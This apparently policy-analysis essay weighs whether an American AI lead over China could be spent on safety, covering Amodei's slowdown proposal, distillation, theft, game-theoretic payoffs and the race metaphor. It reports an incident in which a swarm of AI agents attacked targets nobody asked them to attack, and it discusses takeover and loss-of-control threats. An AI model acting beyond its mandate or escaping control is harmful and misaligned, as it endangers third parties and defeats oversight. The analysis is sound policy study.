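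Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, wants to start using the lead to slow down now, as he argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His first reason is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it is increasingly able to help build its successors. His second is the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

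Amodei also explains why he did not support a slowdown in 2023. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling stronger ones. He thinks today's models are far more informative, and that an extra year or two of alignment research would greatly reduce the risk.

Bauschard (2026) reports in *The Race to What?* that Amodei argues democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow down more than that, he expects those projects to pull ahead and take the alignment risks that American companies had avoided.

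The American government's tests found Chinese models six to eight months behind, so using up the entire American lead would give Amodei's plan at most eight months and leave the two countries level. He wants a year or two, so he needs a longer lead or a Chinese slowdown.

Alongside a slowdown, Amodei's essay urged Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to stop smuggling and remote access to data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Anthropic had already argued that democracies must lead in AI. According to The Decoder, the company expects a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would be about enough, if Washington closes such loopholes and cracks down on distillation.

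But the measures that might lengthen the lead also make a joint slowdown harder to agree on. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that Beijing will not accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place. He proposes that Washington threaten to sharply restrict trade unless China agrees to terms that bind both countries. The threat might work, but a Chinese government that gave in to it would have a strong reason to cheat.

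### Whether a lead lasts long enough to spend

A lead helps with safety only if the leader still has it when it is needed. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that America has about ten times as much computing power as China, and equates that with one or two years of progress. Chinese models are less far behind American ones than that, so Chinese companies are making up part of the difference in other ways.

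One of these is copying. The Decoder reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Chhabra (2025), who works for Anthropic, told the Senate that this kind of copying, known as distillation, was helping Chinese laboratories stay "right on our heels". Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping the practice. But if the charge is right, it also weakens the company's case for leading, because each American advance gives Chinese developers something better to copy.

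Theft could erase a lead faster, because stolen weights would let a rival start from the leader's latest model, though without the leader's staff or computing power. *Against racing to AGI* cites a five-level security scale on which only the highest level would stop a determined attack by a powerful state. It puts AI companies at level two or three and predicts that the next steps up will take more than a few months.

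*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes a dilemma for the United States. If Chinese spies can get into an American superintelligence project, China keeps up and the United States loses its lead. If the project is secure against spying, China has a stronger reason to attack it before it succeeds. China might hold off if it thought it could win, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no lead to use for safety work.

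The United States can still stay ahead by building a better model each time rivals copy one. But that kind of lead is less helpful for safety, because the country would lose it if it stopped for a year to study its latest model.

### Whether the leader would spend it

In the 2013 model, the leader always uses its lead to take more precautions, because a team gains nothing from winning by a wide margin. Real companies do gain from a wide margin, because a better model brings in customers, and their revenue pays for the next one. If a team with a lead of 0.5 and an enmity of 1 used only half that lead for precautions, the chance of disaster would be 75% instead of 50%.

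In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. He also accepts that being ahead "accelerates the field", so a careful company's success can leave everyone with less time. His answer is a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company's good practices spread because recruits and customers ask competitors to match them.

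Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is less trusting. He agrees that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei made his proposal. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Amodei partly answers this objection in his November essay by calling for legislation that requires outside audits and limits how fast AI can improve itself.

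Governments might not use a lead to improve safety. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumed the US government would treat a safety regime as an important goal, whereas the Trump administration has sought dominance and shown little concern about alignment. That judgement looks slightly harsh after the White House Accord of September 2026, though the accord is voluntary. OpenAI's pauses also show that developers near the front of the race sometimes give up time, but only weeks, far less than the year or two Amodei has in mind.

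Slowing down is also hard to time. *Against racing to AGI* accepts that alignment researchers need advanced models, both to study and to use as assistants, so slowing down too early wastes time. But if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. Tests for dangerous abilities also lose most of their value if nobody can stop when a model fails them. The best time to use a lead to slow down is therefore shortly before models become too dangerous to control, which is also when a rival's progress would look most frightening.

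### When the winner loses control

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions used to justify racing also make winning dangerous, whereas the arguments so far treat winning as a benefit. If superintelligence can defeat a great power's armed forces, a country that loses control of it faces something stronger than its own army.

They also think the chance of losing control is higher under those assumptions. A gradual improvement would probably not bring a decisive strategic advantage, since rivals would have time to catch up or interfere. The advantage would have to come from a sudden jump in ability, which leaves engineers the least time to find out whether their methods of control still work. Bauschard finds a related inconsistency in Amodei's September essay, where Amodei warns that AI could escape human control but treats it as an obedient weapon in the passage on China.

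This is the strongest argument against racing, because it doesn't require Americans to care about anyone but themselves. But it doesn't prove that racing is irrational, as Katzke and Futerman show with their own example. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they hold back. If they consider Chinese domination as bad as extinction, they will choose the smaller risk and build it.

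The answer changes if the chance that China builds superintelligence is below 10%. A government that overestimates China's intention to build it could therefore take a risk it would otherwise refuse. An American programme may also raise the estimate by convincing Beijing to start its own.

Rendall and colleagues group the dangers of a race into three kinds: a country might lose the race, the race might lead to war, or humanity might lose control of AI altogether. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races. Speeding up may lower the first risk but tends to raise the other two, so judging a strategy only by its chance of beating China leaves out two of the three dangers.

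Good alignment would not remove every danger. *Against racing to AGI* lists five, including deliberate misuse and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that each do as they are told. Katzke and Futerman add that whoever controlled an obedient superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over fellow citizens too, which would make a coup much easier, so a race meant to protect American democracy might end it even if the United States won.

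### Whether both sides would prefer to stop

Supporters of racing often describe the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back as long as the other does. The table gives one country's payoffs in each case. The first two rows come from *Against racing to AGI*, which sets out the prisoner's dilemma to criticise it.

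| Game | This country's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| | Race | 4 | 2 |
| Trust dilemma | Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| | Race | 2 | 1 |

The danger of losing control can turn the first game into the second. Suppose a country that races alone gets 4 if it keeps control and 0 if it loses control. If the chance of losing control is above 25%, racing alone is worth less on average than the 3 the country would get if both sides held back, so it would rather hold back if its rival does. Anyone who puts the risk at 5% will still see a prisoner's dilemma. People therefore disagree about strategy largely because they disagree about how hard superintelligence would be to control.

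Even in a trust dilemma, a country that expects its rival to race should race too. With the payoffs in the table, holding back is better unless the chance that the rival races is above about 89%. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, that threshold would fall to 50%. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

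Trust would require a way to verify compliance. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, which would make an agreement easier to verify. The distinction is less clear at present, because the companies closest to building superintelligence sell their models to the public and train them in the same kinds of data centres that serve ordinary customers.

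### How well the race metaphor fits

The models share most features of a running race, which has one track, one finish line and one winner, so their conclusions depend on whether AI development resembles one.

The idea of a single winner does not describe AI development well at present. Several companies sell models of similar ability, and which one is best changes every few weeks. Bauschard points out that one country could have the best model while another had more robots, factories or energy, and asks how a small advantage on a test would become military domination. *Against racing to AGI* similarly argues that a small lead might not give a country a decisive strategic advantage if progress is continuous. A country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29.

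If AI could rapidly improve itself, a small lead might quickly grow into a large one, giving the race something like a finish line. IFP, a Washington think tank, finds empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but says people understand much less about how far this would speed up progress in AI's capabilities. A finish line is therefore a serious possibility, but nobody knows where it is or whether a six-month lead would be enough to keep rivals from reaching it too.

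The model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. That is wrong for the dangers AI poses now, because a company in third place can lose control of its agents or release an AI model that helps terrorists. If five developers each have a 2% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 9.6% a year. If the leader became perfectly safe, the total would still be about 7.8%. A careful leader removes only its own share of the danger, unless it can also persuade or force the others to be careful.

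Other assumptions in the model are more realistic. Testing takes time, so safety and speed at least sometimes conflict, and developers watch their competitors closely. But the teams in the model make only one choice, so they cannot learn from accidents as real developers can. This learning could make the real risk lower than the model implies, if early accidents are small.

Companies that compete for customers feel pressure to cut corners with every release, even though their race has no finish line. The benefit of a lead depends much more on whether the race ends. If winning ended it, a leader could use its whole lead to work on safety and still come first. A leader that does this in a continuing race ends up level with its rivals, and the less careful ones keep advancing.
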